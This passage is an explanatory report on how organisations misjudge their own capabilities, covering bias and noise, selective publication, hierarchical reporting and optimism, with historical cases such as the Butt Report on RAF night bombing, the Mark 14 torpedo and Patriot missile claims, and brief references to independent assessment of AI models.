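# How organisations misjudge their own capabilities, and how independent and pooled estimates correct them

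## What does it mean for a capability estimate to be biased?

In the summer of 1941, the crews of RAF Bomber Command, Britain's night-bombing force, repeatedly reported that they had attacked their targets. The Butt Report, a study by a civil servant, compared those claims with photographs from the raids of June and July. The Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963) states that only about a quarter of the claims held up, though the Butt Report's own figure across all targets was nearer a third.

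The crews need not have lied. They navigated largely by dead reckoning, working out their position from speed, heading and elapsed time. The command's scientists later examined the logs of 178 sorties from 1941 and found that the navigator had not fixed the aircraft's position even once on 61 per cent of them. Honest mistakes made the total too high rather than cancelling out, because a crew over the wrong town reported an attack just as a crew over the right one did.

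Armed forces, intelligence agencies, manufacturers and AI developers all make estimates of this kind, and money or freedom of action often depends on the answer. Much regulation also relies on them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers 136 provisions, of which 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party, with some allowing either.

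### Capability, and who estimates it

A capability is what an organisation or system can do under stated conditions, as distinct from what it intends to do or usually does. Performance can vary with those conditions. According to the Air Ministry, in the seven months before March 1942, 33 per cent of the aircraft that Bomber Command sent against German coastal towns attacked the target area, compared with 23 per cent for inland towns outside the Ruhr. An estimate of how many bombers reach the target therefore needs to specify the target, and preferably the weather and equipment as well.

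A self-assessment is an estimate of a capability by the body that owns it, built it or is responsible for it. The broader term "interested estimate" covers any estimate, of one's own capability or a rival's, by a body that gains or loses depending on the answer. For example, an air force makes an interested estimate when it counts an enemy's bombers and uses the count to support a request for interceptors, even though it is not assessing its own capability.

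Organisations have different evidence, incentives and means of correction when they judge themselves than when they judge a rival. An organisation judging itself can test its capabilities directly and repeatedly. Its interests can bias the estimate in either direction, depending on the consequences of the result. An AI developer gains from a high score when it is selling a model, but may gain from a low one when a high score would cross a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. An organisation judging a rival has only fragments of evidence and fills the gaps with assumptions. It has an incentive to overestimate the rival if the rival's strength justifies its own budget. An auditor can check an organisation's self-assessment by visiting and asking for its records, but nobody can audit an enemy's airfields, so correcting an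 estimate of a rival has to wait for a better sensor or for the archives to open.

In both cases the estimator has a stake in the result, which is reason enough to study the two together. A stake makes the estimator interested, but an estimate is biased only if its errors tend to fall in one direction. An interested estimator can therefore be right, while a disinterested one with a badly set instrument will be wrong in the same direction every time.

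### Bias, noise and the squared error

Bias is error that leans in one direction on average and does not shrink when someone repeats the same method. Noise is error that scatters in both directions and shrinks when someone averages the estimates. Statisticians put the two together in the mean squared error, the average of the squared distance between the estimate and the truth:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

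Here bias is the gap between the method's long-run average and the truth, and variance is the average squared distance of single results from that long-run average. The formula comes from writing each error as the bias plus the result's deviation from the long-run average, then squaring and averaging. The cross term drops out because those deviations average zero.

Suppose a machine can complete 30 tasks in 100, and its owner and an outside team each test it. The owner's test gives 30 half the time and 50 half the time. Its long-run average is 40, so its bias is 10. Its variance is 100, so its mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance, is 10² + 100 = 200. The outside team's test gives 15 or 45, equally often. It has no bias and a variance of 225, so its mean squared error is 225. By this measure, a single run of the biased test is slightly more accurate.

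Repeating the tests changes their order, because averaging *n* independent runs divides the variance by *n* but leaves the bias unchanged. The ranges in the table extend two standard errors on either side of each test's long-run average, a common rule of thumb for where most averages will fall.

| Runs averaged | Owner's test: mean squared error | Owner's test: likely range | Outsiders' test: mean squared error | Outsiders' test: likely range |
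|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 20 to 60 | 225 | 0 to 60 |
| 4 | 125 | 30 to 50 | 56 | 15 to 45 |
| 25 | 104 | 36 to 44 | 9 | 24 to 36 |
| 100 | 101 | 38 to 42 | 2 | 27 to 33 |

After one run the owner's range is wide and contains the true value. After 25 runs it is narrow and does not. The owner's team has every statistical reason to feel surer, yet its typical error has only fallen from about 14 to about 10, and there it will stay however long the testing goes on. Nothing in the hundred results would warn the team, either, because the scatter of a test's results measures its noise and carries no information about its bias. (The arithmetic also assumes that the runs err independently. Estimates that have an error in common, through the same data or the same assumption, gain less from averaging.)

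The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, gives an example of this problem in a biological-weapons test whose questions about pathogens may measure little more than general knowledge of microbiology. If so, repeating the test a hundred times would only give a more precise estimate of that general knowledge. According to the Forum, replication by a new team can reveal coding errors, sensitivity to small changes in a prompt, or a skewed scoring method. But a faithful replication of a test that measures the wrong thing will reproduce the wrong answer, so someone has to examine the test's design to find the error.

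### Pooling and cross-checking

A second estimate can be pooled with the first or used to cross-check it. Pooling combines several estimates into one, using a mean, a median or a weighted formula. A cross-check tests an estimate with a separate measurement or review, and the two results need not be combined.

If the two teams each do 25 runs and their averages happen to be 40 and 30, pooling them with equal weights gives 35. Over many such exercises, the pooled estimate has a mean squared error of about 28, compared with 104 for the owner's estimate and 9 for the outsiders'. Pooling keeps half of the owner's bias, even though the result looks like a fair compromise.

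A cross-check compares the two estimates, 40 and 30, to test whether noise could account for the gap. The standard error of the difference is about 3.6, so a gap of 10 is nearly three times what noise would typically produce. At least one of the methods is probably biased. The comparison does not show which, but averaging the estimates would have hidden the discrepancy.

The Forum makes a related distinction among outside assessments of AI models. Some confirm the developer's work by re-running its tests or reviewing its methods and reasoning. In others, which the Forum calls robustness assessments, assessors choose their own methods. The Forum notes that a review of methods can find where a test systematically over- or underestimates a risk, but will miss mistakes that appear only when someone runs the test. That is a fair argument for doing both, although the Forum's members are the firms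 being assessed.

### First, second and third parties

Two communities classify assessors as first-, second- or third-party, but they mean different things by these labels. For product testing, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines a first-party assessment as one done by the provider of the product. A second-party assessment is done by someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a prospective buyer. A third-party assessment is done by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product. A consultant who acts for the provider and under its control still counts as first-party.

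Writers on AI would class that consultant as second-party. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, uses first-party to mean in-house, second-party to mean contracted and third-party to mean independent. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, also refer to first-party developers and second-party contractors, and they value third parties partly for their lack of commercial and contractual ties to the developer. This report uses the AI meanings from here on, so a second-party assessor is one who works under contract to the body whose system is being assessed. Usage varies even within AI. The Forum's "third-party" assessments include specialists whom a developer engages to add expertise or capacity during a busy period of testing, although these specialists are second-party under the contractual definition.

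ISO/IEC distinguish independence, which is freedom from another body's control or authority, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. An outsider can often establish independence by reading contracts, but can judge impartiality, if at all, only from the pattern of results. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) sets a more demanding standard for AI. Evaluators must be able to choose methods, interpret results and publish without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computing and model access. They must also have the means to run and repeat tests and to continue this work over time. A university laboratory with no contract could fail this standard if the developer can switch off its access.

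Outsiders also have a disadvantage, because they know the system less well than insiders and often do not know what to look for. In terms of the formula, an outside assessment may remove bias but add variance, which is why the outsiders did worse on a single run in the example above. This is one reason why Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, distrust companies "checking their own homework" but do not settle for assessment from public information either. They define an audit as third-party verification with deep, secure access to non-public information, so that the auditor is both independent and well informed.

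### What can serve as the truth

To call an estimate biased is to claim that somebody knows the right answer, or near enough. Three things commonly stand in for it.

The most familiar way to check an estimate is against later records, such as archives, surveys of the ground after a war, or the accounts of a firm that has since gone bankrupt. Photographic reconnaissance, for example, showed that oil plants Bomber Command claimed to have put out of action were intact and working. Such records tend to arrive too late to inform the decision, and the people who kept them may have had their own interests.

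Direct measurement is quicker, but each instrument measures only one quantity. A photograph taken at the moment of bombing shows where the aircraft was, but not what the bombs destroyed. Bomber Command's scientists therefore reconstructed each raid by combining the crew's report, the bombing photograph and a damage report that specialists drew up from daylight pictures. Occasionally the reference used for a measurement is itself wrong. Oboe was a radar system that told a crew when to release its bombs. When the RAF calibrated it by bombing unused targets in France, it found discrepancies in the survey grid behind its maps.

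In a controlled trial, the tester fixes the conditions and compares performance with and without the thing being tested, ideally assigning people to the two groups at random. This is the cleanest way to isolate an effect, provided the conditions resemble the ones that matter. Before Gee, a radio navigation aid, entered service in March 1942, the scientists supervised flare-dropping trials over the Isle of Man, under chosen conditions but without random assignment, using the best crews of one bomber group. Good results there would not have shown how well an average crew could do over Essen under fire. To allow for this, the scientists usually followed service trials of new equipment with an analysis of average crews in training, and then an analysis of performance on real operations.

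### When no such truth exists

Often there is no archive, photograph or trial to check an estimate against. Bommasani and colleagues observe that medicine can often give priority to randomised trials, but that the science of AI evaluation is too immature for that. They therefore also accept historical comparison, modelling, simulation and adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Accepting more kinds of evidence does not make any one kind reliable, but it lets the estimator check each against the others.

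The next hour of testing is then usually better spent on a second method than on another run of the first. If the two methods disagree by more than noise would explain, that is evidence of bias. Agreement is reassuring only to the extent that the methods could have disagreed. Two tests that use the same doubtful questions could not have disagreed by much, so their agreement offers little reassurance.

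It also helps to work out whether an error would make the estimate too high or too low. A machine that completes a task fairly can do it, but a failure shows only that the testers did not get the machine to succeed with the tools and time they had. A low score is therefore closer to a lower bound on the machine's ability than to a best estimate of it, especially when the testers wanted a low score.

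The stated range should include a judgement about bias as well as the sampling error. The owner's team, with its estimate of 40 plus or minus 4, might judge that its method could be out by 10 in either direction, and report 26 to 54. No formula can supply that extra width, but the range now includes the true value of 30. If the people who make an estimate also write down its date, method, assumptions and conditions, later records can still prove it wrong.

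## Why do organisations misjudge their own capabilities?

In the example above, a machine could complete 30 tasks in 100 but its owner's test averaged 40, a bias of 10 that was assumed rather than explained. An owner can produce such a bias by lying, but it can also arise when nobody lies, through the choice of which result to publish, the layers of management between a test and a decision, or ordinary optimism. The error can also make an organisation look less capable than it is, since an owner who gains from a low score can get one in several of the same ways.

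### What an interested expert can convey

Suppose the head of a programme knows how well a system works, and a minister who does not must decide how far to rely on it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models this situation. A sender observes the truth and sends a message, and a receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Economists call this cheap talk, because the messages are free to send and the receiver cannot verify them.

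Wolitzky's MIT lecture notes, *Cheap Talk* (2024), set out a simple version in which the true capability θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The minister chooses a level of reliance, *a*, and suffers a loss of (a − θ)². The programme head's loss is (a − θ − b)², so the head always wants the minister's reliance to exceed the true capability by *b*. Economists call *b* the sender's bias, but "stake" is a safer word because *b* measures the difference between what the head and the minister want, not an error in an estimate.

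Let the stake be 0.1. Exact and honest reports cannot last. If the minister took them at face value, a head who knew that the true figure was 0.5 would report 0.6. The minister would learn to subtract 0.1, the head would then report 0.7, and so on. Vaguer claims can survive. The head can credibly say "low" or "high" if the boundary between the two, *x*, falls where a head with exactly that capability does not care which word to use. On hearing "low", the minister knows only that θ is between 0 and *x*, and chooses the middle, x/2. On hearing "high", the minister chooses (1 + x)/2. The head at the boundary would like x + b, and has no preference between the words if that point is halfway between the minister's two responses:

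x + b = ½ [x/2 + (1 + x)/2], so x = ½ − 2b

With a stake of 0.1, the cut between "low" and "high" is at 0.3. The minister responds to "low" with 0.15 and to "high" with 0.65. A head at 0.3 would like 0.4, which is 0.25 away from each response, and so has no reason to prefer either claim. A cut at 0.5 would not hold, because the minister's responses would then be 0.25 and 0.75. A head at 0.45 would want 0.55, which is nearer to 0.75, and would claim "high" despite being below the cut.

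The head can convey finer distinctions only when their interests are closer to the minister's. Dean's (2017) derivation in *Cheap Talk*, lecture notes from Columbia University, implies that an equilibrium can have *N* different messages only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1, where b is the head's stake. A stake of 0.02 allows five messages, 0.05 allows three and 0.1 allows only two. At 0.25 or more, the cut between two messages would fall at zero or below, so talk conveys nothing. These are upper limits, since there is always another equilibrium in which the minister ignores the head.

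Strategic reporting of this kind adds noise to the minister's estimate but need not bias it. The systems that the head calls "high" really do average 0.65, and those the head calls "low" average 0.15. The minister's expected squared error is about 0.031, compared with 0.083 with no report and zero if the head reported honestly. The minister would do better to let the head decide, which would reduce the expected squared error to 0.1², or 0.01.

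Claims become inflated when lying can lead to a penalty, such as after an audit, or when falsifying the figures takes time. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, found that in such a model almost every sender claims to be better than it is. The receiver expects this and adjusts, so the inflation does not systematically deceive anyone. But senders must keep exaggerating, because a receiver who is used to inflated claims will also mark down a truthful one.

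All this assumes a receiver who knows the sender's stake and reasons correctly about it. In laboratory experiments, Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, found that less information passed as interests diverged, as the theory predicts. Yet senders revealed more than they should have in theory, and receivers relied on them more. Chung and Harbaugh tested a game in which an expert, like a salesperson, recommends one of two products to a customer who may also buy nothing. Customers partially discounted a recommendation when they knew that it earned the expert more. A minister who does not know the stake cannot choose the right discount, and it is then that an inflated claim becomes a biased estimate. (Consulting a second expert with the opposite stake may help.)

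### Publishing the best result

An organisation can also mislead without saying anything false, by running several tests and publishing only the best result. Suppose it runs ten unbiased, equally precise tests with independent, normally distributed errors. The best result falls below a given point only if all ten do, so its median is about 1.5 standard deviations above the true value. Its mean is slightly higher, at 1.54. For a machine that completes 30 tasks in 100, and tests with a standard deviation of 5 tasks, the effect grows with the number of tests as follows.

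| Tests run | Average of the best result, in standard deviations above the truth | Average published score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 34 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 38 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 40 |

If the owner runs thirty tests and publishes the best score, that score averages 40, the same as the owner's biased test in the earlier example, although none of the thirty tests is biased. An owner who wanted a low score could instead publish the worst of ten tests, which would average 22. To allow for this selection, a reader needs to know how many tests the owner ran and how much their results scatter, so the owner should publish the number of tests with the result.

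The same effect can occur even when nobody hides anything. A firm that evaluates several designs and develops the one with the highest estimate will tend to pick one it has overrated, and will be disappointed later. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. If three options have equal value and their estimates have a standard deviation of one, the chosen option will fall short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. The shortfall is smaller when one option is clearly better, because the choice then depends less on errors in the estimates.

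As the gap between options widens, the expected disappointment shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first thought. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), they reported an error in their simulation. When the options are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 they had published. When the options are two standard deviations apart, it is 0.21, even though the analyst picks the best option 92 per cent of the time.

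The simplest cure is to test the winner again and use only the new result, since luck in the first round does not carry over to a fresh test. Where that costs too much, *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay on Smith and Winkler's work, recommends a Bayesian correction, which pulls each estimate towards what the analyst would have expected before seeing it:

corrected estimate = w × test result + (1 − w) × prior expectation

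Here *w* is the variance among comparable systems divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the test. If comparable systems average 30 with a standard deviation of 5, and the test's standard deviation is also 5, then *w* is one half and a score of 38 becomes 34. But someone has to choose the comparable systems, and a firm that thinks its product is exceptional will set the prior expectation high and correct very little.

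### Figures that pass up a hierarchy

The people who make decisions in an organisation seldom test its capabilities themselves, so they rely on what their subordinates report. In *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), the economist Anthony Downs stressed that an official's promotion and salary depend on superiors. Officials therefore have a reason to play up information that reflects well on them and play down the rest.

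Small distortions compound if they are all in the same direction. If four layers of management each add 5 per cent to a figure, the result is about 22 per cent too high (1.05⁴ ≈ 1.22). A unit that can fly 100 sorties a day is then reported at the top as able to fly 122, though each official only rounded up. If each layer were as likely to subtract 5 per cent as to add it, the errors would mostly offset one another. Managers overstate figures where their superiors reward good news, but can understate them where reporting a shortage brings in money.

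Downs recognised that superiors discount the reports they receive, having often inflated their own on the way up. But a fixed discount is accurate only for the average subordinate. A minister who assumes that reports are inflated by 22 per cent will read an honest 100 as 82, and the honest unit will look weak beside its neighbours. Downs also suggested getting around the problem through sources outside the bureau, overlapping responsibilities and direct contact with the lower ranks.

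The 5 per cent is an illustration, not a measured rate. Nearly half a century after Downs's book, *Corporate Hierarchy and Vertical Information Flow Inside the Firm* (Reitzig and Maciejovsky, 2015) still reported that little was known about how hierarchies affect managers' willingness to pass information upward.

### Planning from one's own case

*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo, describes a team of Kahneman's that was writing a school curriculum. The members separately estimated that they needed between 18 and 30 months to finish a draft, but the team took eight years. After the members had given their estimates, Kahneman asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40 per cent had never finished, and that none of the others had taken less than seven years.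 He already knew this when he made his own estimate, which fell in the same range as everybody else's.

Members of an organisation judge a project by looking at the plan, the people and the obstacles they can see, and imagining how the work will proceed. Kahneman and Lovallo called this the inside view. It generally makes an organisation overestimate what it can deliver, because a plan describes the route to success and leaves out most of the ways to fail. Each of these may be unlikely on its own, but the chance that at least one will happen can be high. If a project has ten necessary steps, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of going to plan, the chance that they all do is only about 60 per cent.

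In the outside view, a forecaster picks a class of similar projects, finds out how they turned out, and departs from that record only for good reason. This works well for roads and school textbooks, which have long records. It is harder to apply to a capability that nobody has built before, and a forecaster with a stake in the outcome can always argue for a flattering class. Even so, an outsider can see that a class is badly chosen and propose another, but has much less basis for disputing the private confidence of a team that knows its own plan.

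### Tests designed by the builder

Experience can correct optimism only if the organisation hears about its failures. The people who build a product often design its tests too, using the same assumptions for both. Suppose a product will meet ten kinds of conditions equally often, but its engineers have thought of only eight. They test it in those eight and fix faults until it works 95 per cent of the time. In the two they overlooked, it works half the time. The engineers will report a success rate of 95 per cent, but users will experience 86 per cent. Further testing and fixing widens the gap if it improves the product only in the eight conditions tested. The Bomber Command crews had a similar difficulty, because their reports relied on the same navigation that had taken them to the wrong town.

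This mechanism usually makes the estimate too high, since people build things to handle the conditions they foresee. It can also make the estimate too low, which is the main concern for an organisation worried about dangerous uses. A team that has not imagined some use of its system will not test for it, and so will not discover that the system can do it.

### Which way the incentives push

An organisation's incentive to lean one way or the other depends on what it wants from the person reading the estimate.

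| What the organisation is doing | Answer that helps it | Likely direction of error | What may expose the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling a product | The product performs well | Too high | Customers' own trials |
| Defending a budget | Past spending has bought a strong capability | Too high | An audit or an exercise |
| Avoiding a regulatory trigger | The capability or risk is below the trigger | Too low | An outside test or an accident |
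| Asking for more resources | There is a large gap now, which money would close | Too low for today, too high for the future | Performance before and after the money arrives |

These pressures don't show that an organisation has misjudged itself, because it may resist them. It may also face several at once. A bank wants to look strong to investors, but when its own model sets the capital it must hold, it gains from a low estimate of risk. An AI developer near a capability threshold is in a similar position.

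An incentive distorts an estimate more when the reader cannot check it. In the political economist William Niskanen's model of bureaucracy, as summarised by Miller and Moe, a bureau wants a larger budget and effectively has a monopoly of information about what its services really cost. It uses that monopoly to get more money than society would want it to have. In a RAND report for the Pentagon's research agency, Stockfisch wrote that he did not expect the information available to defence managers to improve until they recognised how incentives affected its quality.

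### Deception or honest optimism

The remedy depends on whether people believe their own flattering estimates, because a penalty may deter lying but does little to correct a sincere mistake. The fullest debate on this question concerns the cost of public works, where a low cost estimate is in effect a high estimate of what the promoter can build for the money.

Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, compared estimated with actual costs in 258 transport projects. Costs exceeded the estimate in almost nine projects out of ten, and the average overrun across all the projects was 28 per cent. They argued that honest technical mistakes would have produced overestimates as well as underestimates, and that honest optimists would have learned from their errors, yet the overruns had not shrunk in 70 years. They concluded that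 promoters were misrepresenting costs to get projects approved, and called this lying. Flyvbjerg later gave optimism more weight. In *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2009), he, Massimo Garbuio and Lovallo treated optimism and deliberate misrepresentation as complementary explanations.

Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost Overruns and Demand Shortfalls*, showed that selection could produce overruns without lies or optimism. A government that chooses among many proposals using unbiased but noisy estimates tends to approve the ones whose costs it has underestimated. This is the optimizer's curse again, and it weakens both of the 2002 arguments because it makes the errors one-sided among approved projects and persists until someone corrects for selection. It is less clear whether the effect is strong enough to account for overruns in nine projects out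 of ten.

In *Debunking Fake News in a Post-Truth Era*, Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018) argued that an early estimate often precedes the detailed design, so comparing it with the final cost can count later additions to a project as errors in the estimate. They also argued, rightly, that a gap between two figures cannot establish anyone's intent. The 2002 data are good evidence that the estimates tended to err in one direction, but much weaker evidence of why.

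Other evidence could separate the explanations. The most direct is an organisation's internal figures. If it plans its own cash or staffing around a less flattering number than the one it publishes, it does not believe the published one. Investigators can also compare estimates made under different incentives. A sincere optimist should be about as optimistic in an anonymous estimate, when paid for accuracy, as in a bid for funds. Optimism alone also does not explain why an organisation would rate the same ability highly for customers and poorly for a regulator. To test for selection, investigators would compare estimates with outcomes for all proposals, including rejected ones, though rejected projects seldom have outcomes.

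Without a confession or a document showing intent, none of this evidence quite proves that people are lying. They can sincerely come to believe what is in their interest to believe, and their estimates will then follow the incentive just as a liar's would.

### Overconfidence among national security officials

People can also make bad misjudgements when they have little to gain from the answer. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports a survey of 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were students at four institutions for advanced military education. They were surveyed in nineteen sessions between 2015 and 2023, and over 90 per cent of students took part in most sessions. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, which produced 63,130 judgements. Most statements concerned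 present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world, and some were forecasts.

Statements to which the officials gave a 90 per cent chance were true 57 per cent of the time. When they expressed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Friedman scored each person by the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better, and answering "50 per cent" to everything earns 0.250. The officials averaged 0.280, and 68 per cent of them did worse than 0.250. The statements they thought likelier were true more often, so they did know something, but their overconfidence roughly cancelled out the benefit of that knowledge. If they had been less certain every time, 96 per cent of them would have scored better.

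In a second experiment, officials tended to overestimate the chance that whichever proposition they were given was true. For example, some estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, while others estimated the chance of the reverse. The two average estimates should add up to about 100 per cent. Across 280 questions of this kind, the mean total was 110 per cent, and the total exceeded 100 per cent for 244 of them. If people in a procurement office have the same habit, they will be more optimistic when asked whether a system will be ready than when asked whether it will be late.

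A brief warning reduced the errors. Friedman randomly chose some participants to spend about two minutes reading how overconfident earlier groups had been. They averaged 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others, almost entirely because they gave more cautious answers. The survey did not follow them afterwards, so the reading may have changed their answers that day without improving their judgement for long. Still, even a short-lived improvement after a warning is more consistent with honest error than with deceit.

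Friedman says he measured excess certainty, which differs from an inflated view of one's own ability because an official can also be too sure that a weapon will fail. The officials also answered a survey quickly and alone, whereas an organisation's estimate passes through drafts, reviews and committees. Friedman cites research in which groups reduced their members' biases, and other research in which they reproduced or worsened them.

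Friedman also reviews studies of finished intelligence work, which reached different results. David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit and found them underconfident. Nicholas Miller found that 199 American judgements about nuclear proliferation were quite overconfident at first but improved over time. An organisation can thus end up more cautious than the people in it. It can also learn from its past accuracy, but only if it keeps a record. According to Friedman, the US intelligence community has traditionally resisted collecting systematic data on its own accuracy, on the grounds that the results could expose analysts to excessive criticism.

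## What happened when outsiders measured military performance?

An armed force can go to war overrating its own weapons and keep overrating them for years if nobody measures the results. A civil servant measured the results for Britain's night bombers in 1941, submarine officers for an American torpedo in 1942, and congressional auditors for the Patriot missile in 1992. From 2010, an inspector general examined the ratings of the Afghan army and police. All found fault with the official estimates, but some could get closer than others to a correct one.

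### British night bombing, 1941

David Bensusan-Butt, who wrote the Butt Report, worked in the War Cabinet's secretariat as an assistant to Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, so his career did not depend on the RAF. The RAF had claimed in a briefing paper for the Cabinet that "a large proportion" of its bombs were hitting their targets, according to War History Online's *Revealing the Ineffectiveness of Early British Night-Bombing Raids*.

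Bomber Command had been less sure in April 1940, when it concluded that the average crew could not be relied on to find and attack a target at night except in the very best visibility (quoted in Wakelam, 2011, *Bomber Harris and Precision Bombing*). Days later, the Air Ministry told the command to concentrate on night raids anyway, because it was losing too many aircraft by day.

By 1941 some bombers carried a camera that took a photograph automatically when the crew released the bombs. Butt compared about 650 of these photographs, from some 100 raids between 2 June and 25 July, with the records of what the crews had attacked. He checked only whether each aircraft had come within five miles of its target. This was a lenient test, since a circle of that radius covers nearly 80 square miles.

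| Aircraft recorded as attacking | Share within five miles of the target |
|---|---|
| All targets | 1 in 3 |
| French ports | 2 in 3 |
| Germany as a whole | 1 in 4 |
| The Ruhr | 1 in 10 |
| Any target, full moon | 2 in 5 |
| Any target, new moon | 1 in 15 |

All these figures leave out aircraft that turned back or found nothing to attack, and Butt warned that the share of all aircraft sent was lower. If two-thirds of the aircraft sent were recorded as attacking, for example, a third of those would be only 22 per cent of the force. Later accounts often mix up the denominators. War History Online gives one in five as the share for crews who reported a successful attack, but that looks more like a figure for all aircraft sent. The quarter given in the Air Ministry's own history matches Butt's result for Germany alone.

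Senior RAF officers disputed the statistics, objecting that the weather had been poor and that the photographs covered only a small part of the effort. Poor weather may well have lowered the scores, but even under a full moon three aircraft in five were more than five miles from the target. The weather also does not rebut the main criticism, because crews who could not see the ground had still reported attacks.

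The sample size was not a serious weakness either. If the 650 photographs were independent, the overall figure of one in three would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Crews on the same raid flew through the same cloud, so the photographs were not fully independent, but even if each raid counts as a single observation, the likely range is only about 24 to 43 per cent. Bias could have made the figure less accurate than this if squadrons had given the cameras mainly to their worst navigators, but they had no obvious reason to do that. Post-war studies support Butt, finding that 49 per cent of the bombs dropped between May 1940 and May 1941 fell in open country.

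The Air Staff also replied with its own calculation. In September 1941 its bombing directorate extrapolated from the damage to British cities and estimated that 4,000 bombers could destroy the 43 German towns with more than 100,000 people. Sir Charles Portal, the Chief of the Air Staff, argued that such a force could win the war in six months. This was an estimate of what a much larger force might do to whole towns, and it did not refute Butt's finding about the existing force.

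The finding changed how the command worked. Wakelam describes how scientists in the command's new operational research section recommended better methods to the staff. In February 1942, partly because of the same navigational problems, the Air Ministry directed the command to attack the morale of the enemy population, especially that of industrial workers. The RAF narrowed the gap between its claims and its results partly by navigating better and partly by choosing bigger targets.

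Crews' reports were still unreliable. After a raid on Mannheim in May 1942, many crews were certain they had recognised and bombed the town, but the photographs showed that nearly the whole force had bombed forest fires and possibly decoys. The Government of Canada's *The Offensive at Risk*, a chapter of an official history, quotes the furious letter from their commander, Arthur Harris, to his subordinates. Harris treated the photographs as "incontrovertible". A year earlier, he might have had only the crews' reports to go on.

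The photographs had limits too. At Rostock that April, 52 of them showed the target area after the fourth raid and 13 showed the Heinkel aircraft factory, but the factory was back at full production within three days.

### The Mark 14 torpedo, 1942–43

The Mark 14 was the standard torpedo of American fleet submarines when the United States entered the war. Captains soon complained that well-aimed shots were passing under enemy ships without exploding. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, which had developed and tested the torpedo, blamed poor aim and maintenance. It had some reason to doubt the complaints, because captains who missed had a motive to blame the torpedo.

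In *Silent Victory* (1975), the historian and former submariner Clay Blair describes the test that decided the matter. On 20 June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded the submarines based in Western Australia, had his men hang a fishing net near Albany. The submarine *Skipjack* then fired a torpedo set to run at 10 feet, and it tore a hole in the net at 25 feet. American submarines had by then fired about 800 torpedoes in combat.

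The Bureau rejected the result, saying that Lockwood's men had not trimmed the torpedo properly, so its weight and balance differed from those of a live one. This was a fair objection to a test with so few shots, so Lockwood fired more torpedoes with the trim corrected, and they also ran deep. Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, then pressed the Bureau to run its own new tests, and on 1 August it conceded that the Mark 14 ran about 10 feet too deep.

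The Bureau had missed the fault because of the way it measured depth. A torpedo senses its depth from water pressure, which rises as it goes deeper. On the Mark 14, the opening that sensed this pressure was in the tapering tail, where water rushing past lowered the pressure. If the flow lowers it by the equivalent of 10 feet of water, a torpedo set for 10 feet will settle at 20, where the pressure at the opening equals the normal pressure at 10 feet.

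To check the depth, the testers put a recorder in the torpedo, but it also worked by pressure and its position gave it the same flaw. When the torpedo ran at 20 feet, the recorder also registered 10. The setting and the reading agreed run after run because they shared the same error. The Bureau also tested with practice heads that were lighter than live warheads, which hid part of the problem. Lockwood's net was crude, but it did not depend on pressure, so the torpedo's flaw could not affect it.

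Correcting the depth at which the torpedo ran exposed other faults. Its magnetic exploder, meant to go off beneath a ship's keel, often fired early or not at all. In June 1943 Admiral Chester Nimitz ordered the Pacific Fleet to disconnect it. Captains then had to rely on the contact exploder, which was meant to fire when the torpedo struck a hull. A month later the submarine *Tinosa* hit a stopped tanker with one torpedo after another, and most failed to explode. Her captain brought his last remaining torpedo home for inspection.

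Lockwood, by now in command at Pearl Harbor, had torpedoes fired at an underwater cliff and dummy warheads dropped from a crane onto a steel plate. Seven out of ten exploders failed in square hits because the impact jammed the firing pin. Exploders worked more often in glancing hits, so the shots that captains had aimed best were the most likely to fail. Workshops at Pearl Harbor made better pins that autumn, nearly two years after the United States had entered the war. The depth fault had helped to hide the pin's weakness, because a torpedo's contact exploder doesn't hit anything when the torpedo passes under a hull.

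### The Patriot missile, 1991

Nobody could repeat the Gulf War of 1991 to check a doubtful result, as Lockwood could with his torpedo tests. During the war, American Patriot missiles were fired at the Scuds that Iraq was launching at Israel and Saudi Arabia. On 15 February President George H. W. Bush told workers at Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer, that it had intercepted 41 of the 42 Scuds it had engaged, as The Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed* reports. The official figures fell steadily after the war.

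| Date | Claim or finding | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| February 1991 | 41 of 42 (98 per cent) | Scuds intercepted |
| December 1991 | Over 80 per cent in Saudi Arabia, over 50 per cent in Israel | Successful engagements within the defended areas |
| April 1992 | Over 70 per cent in Saudi Arabia, over 40 per cent in Israel | Successful engagements, after the Army redid its analysis |
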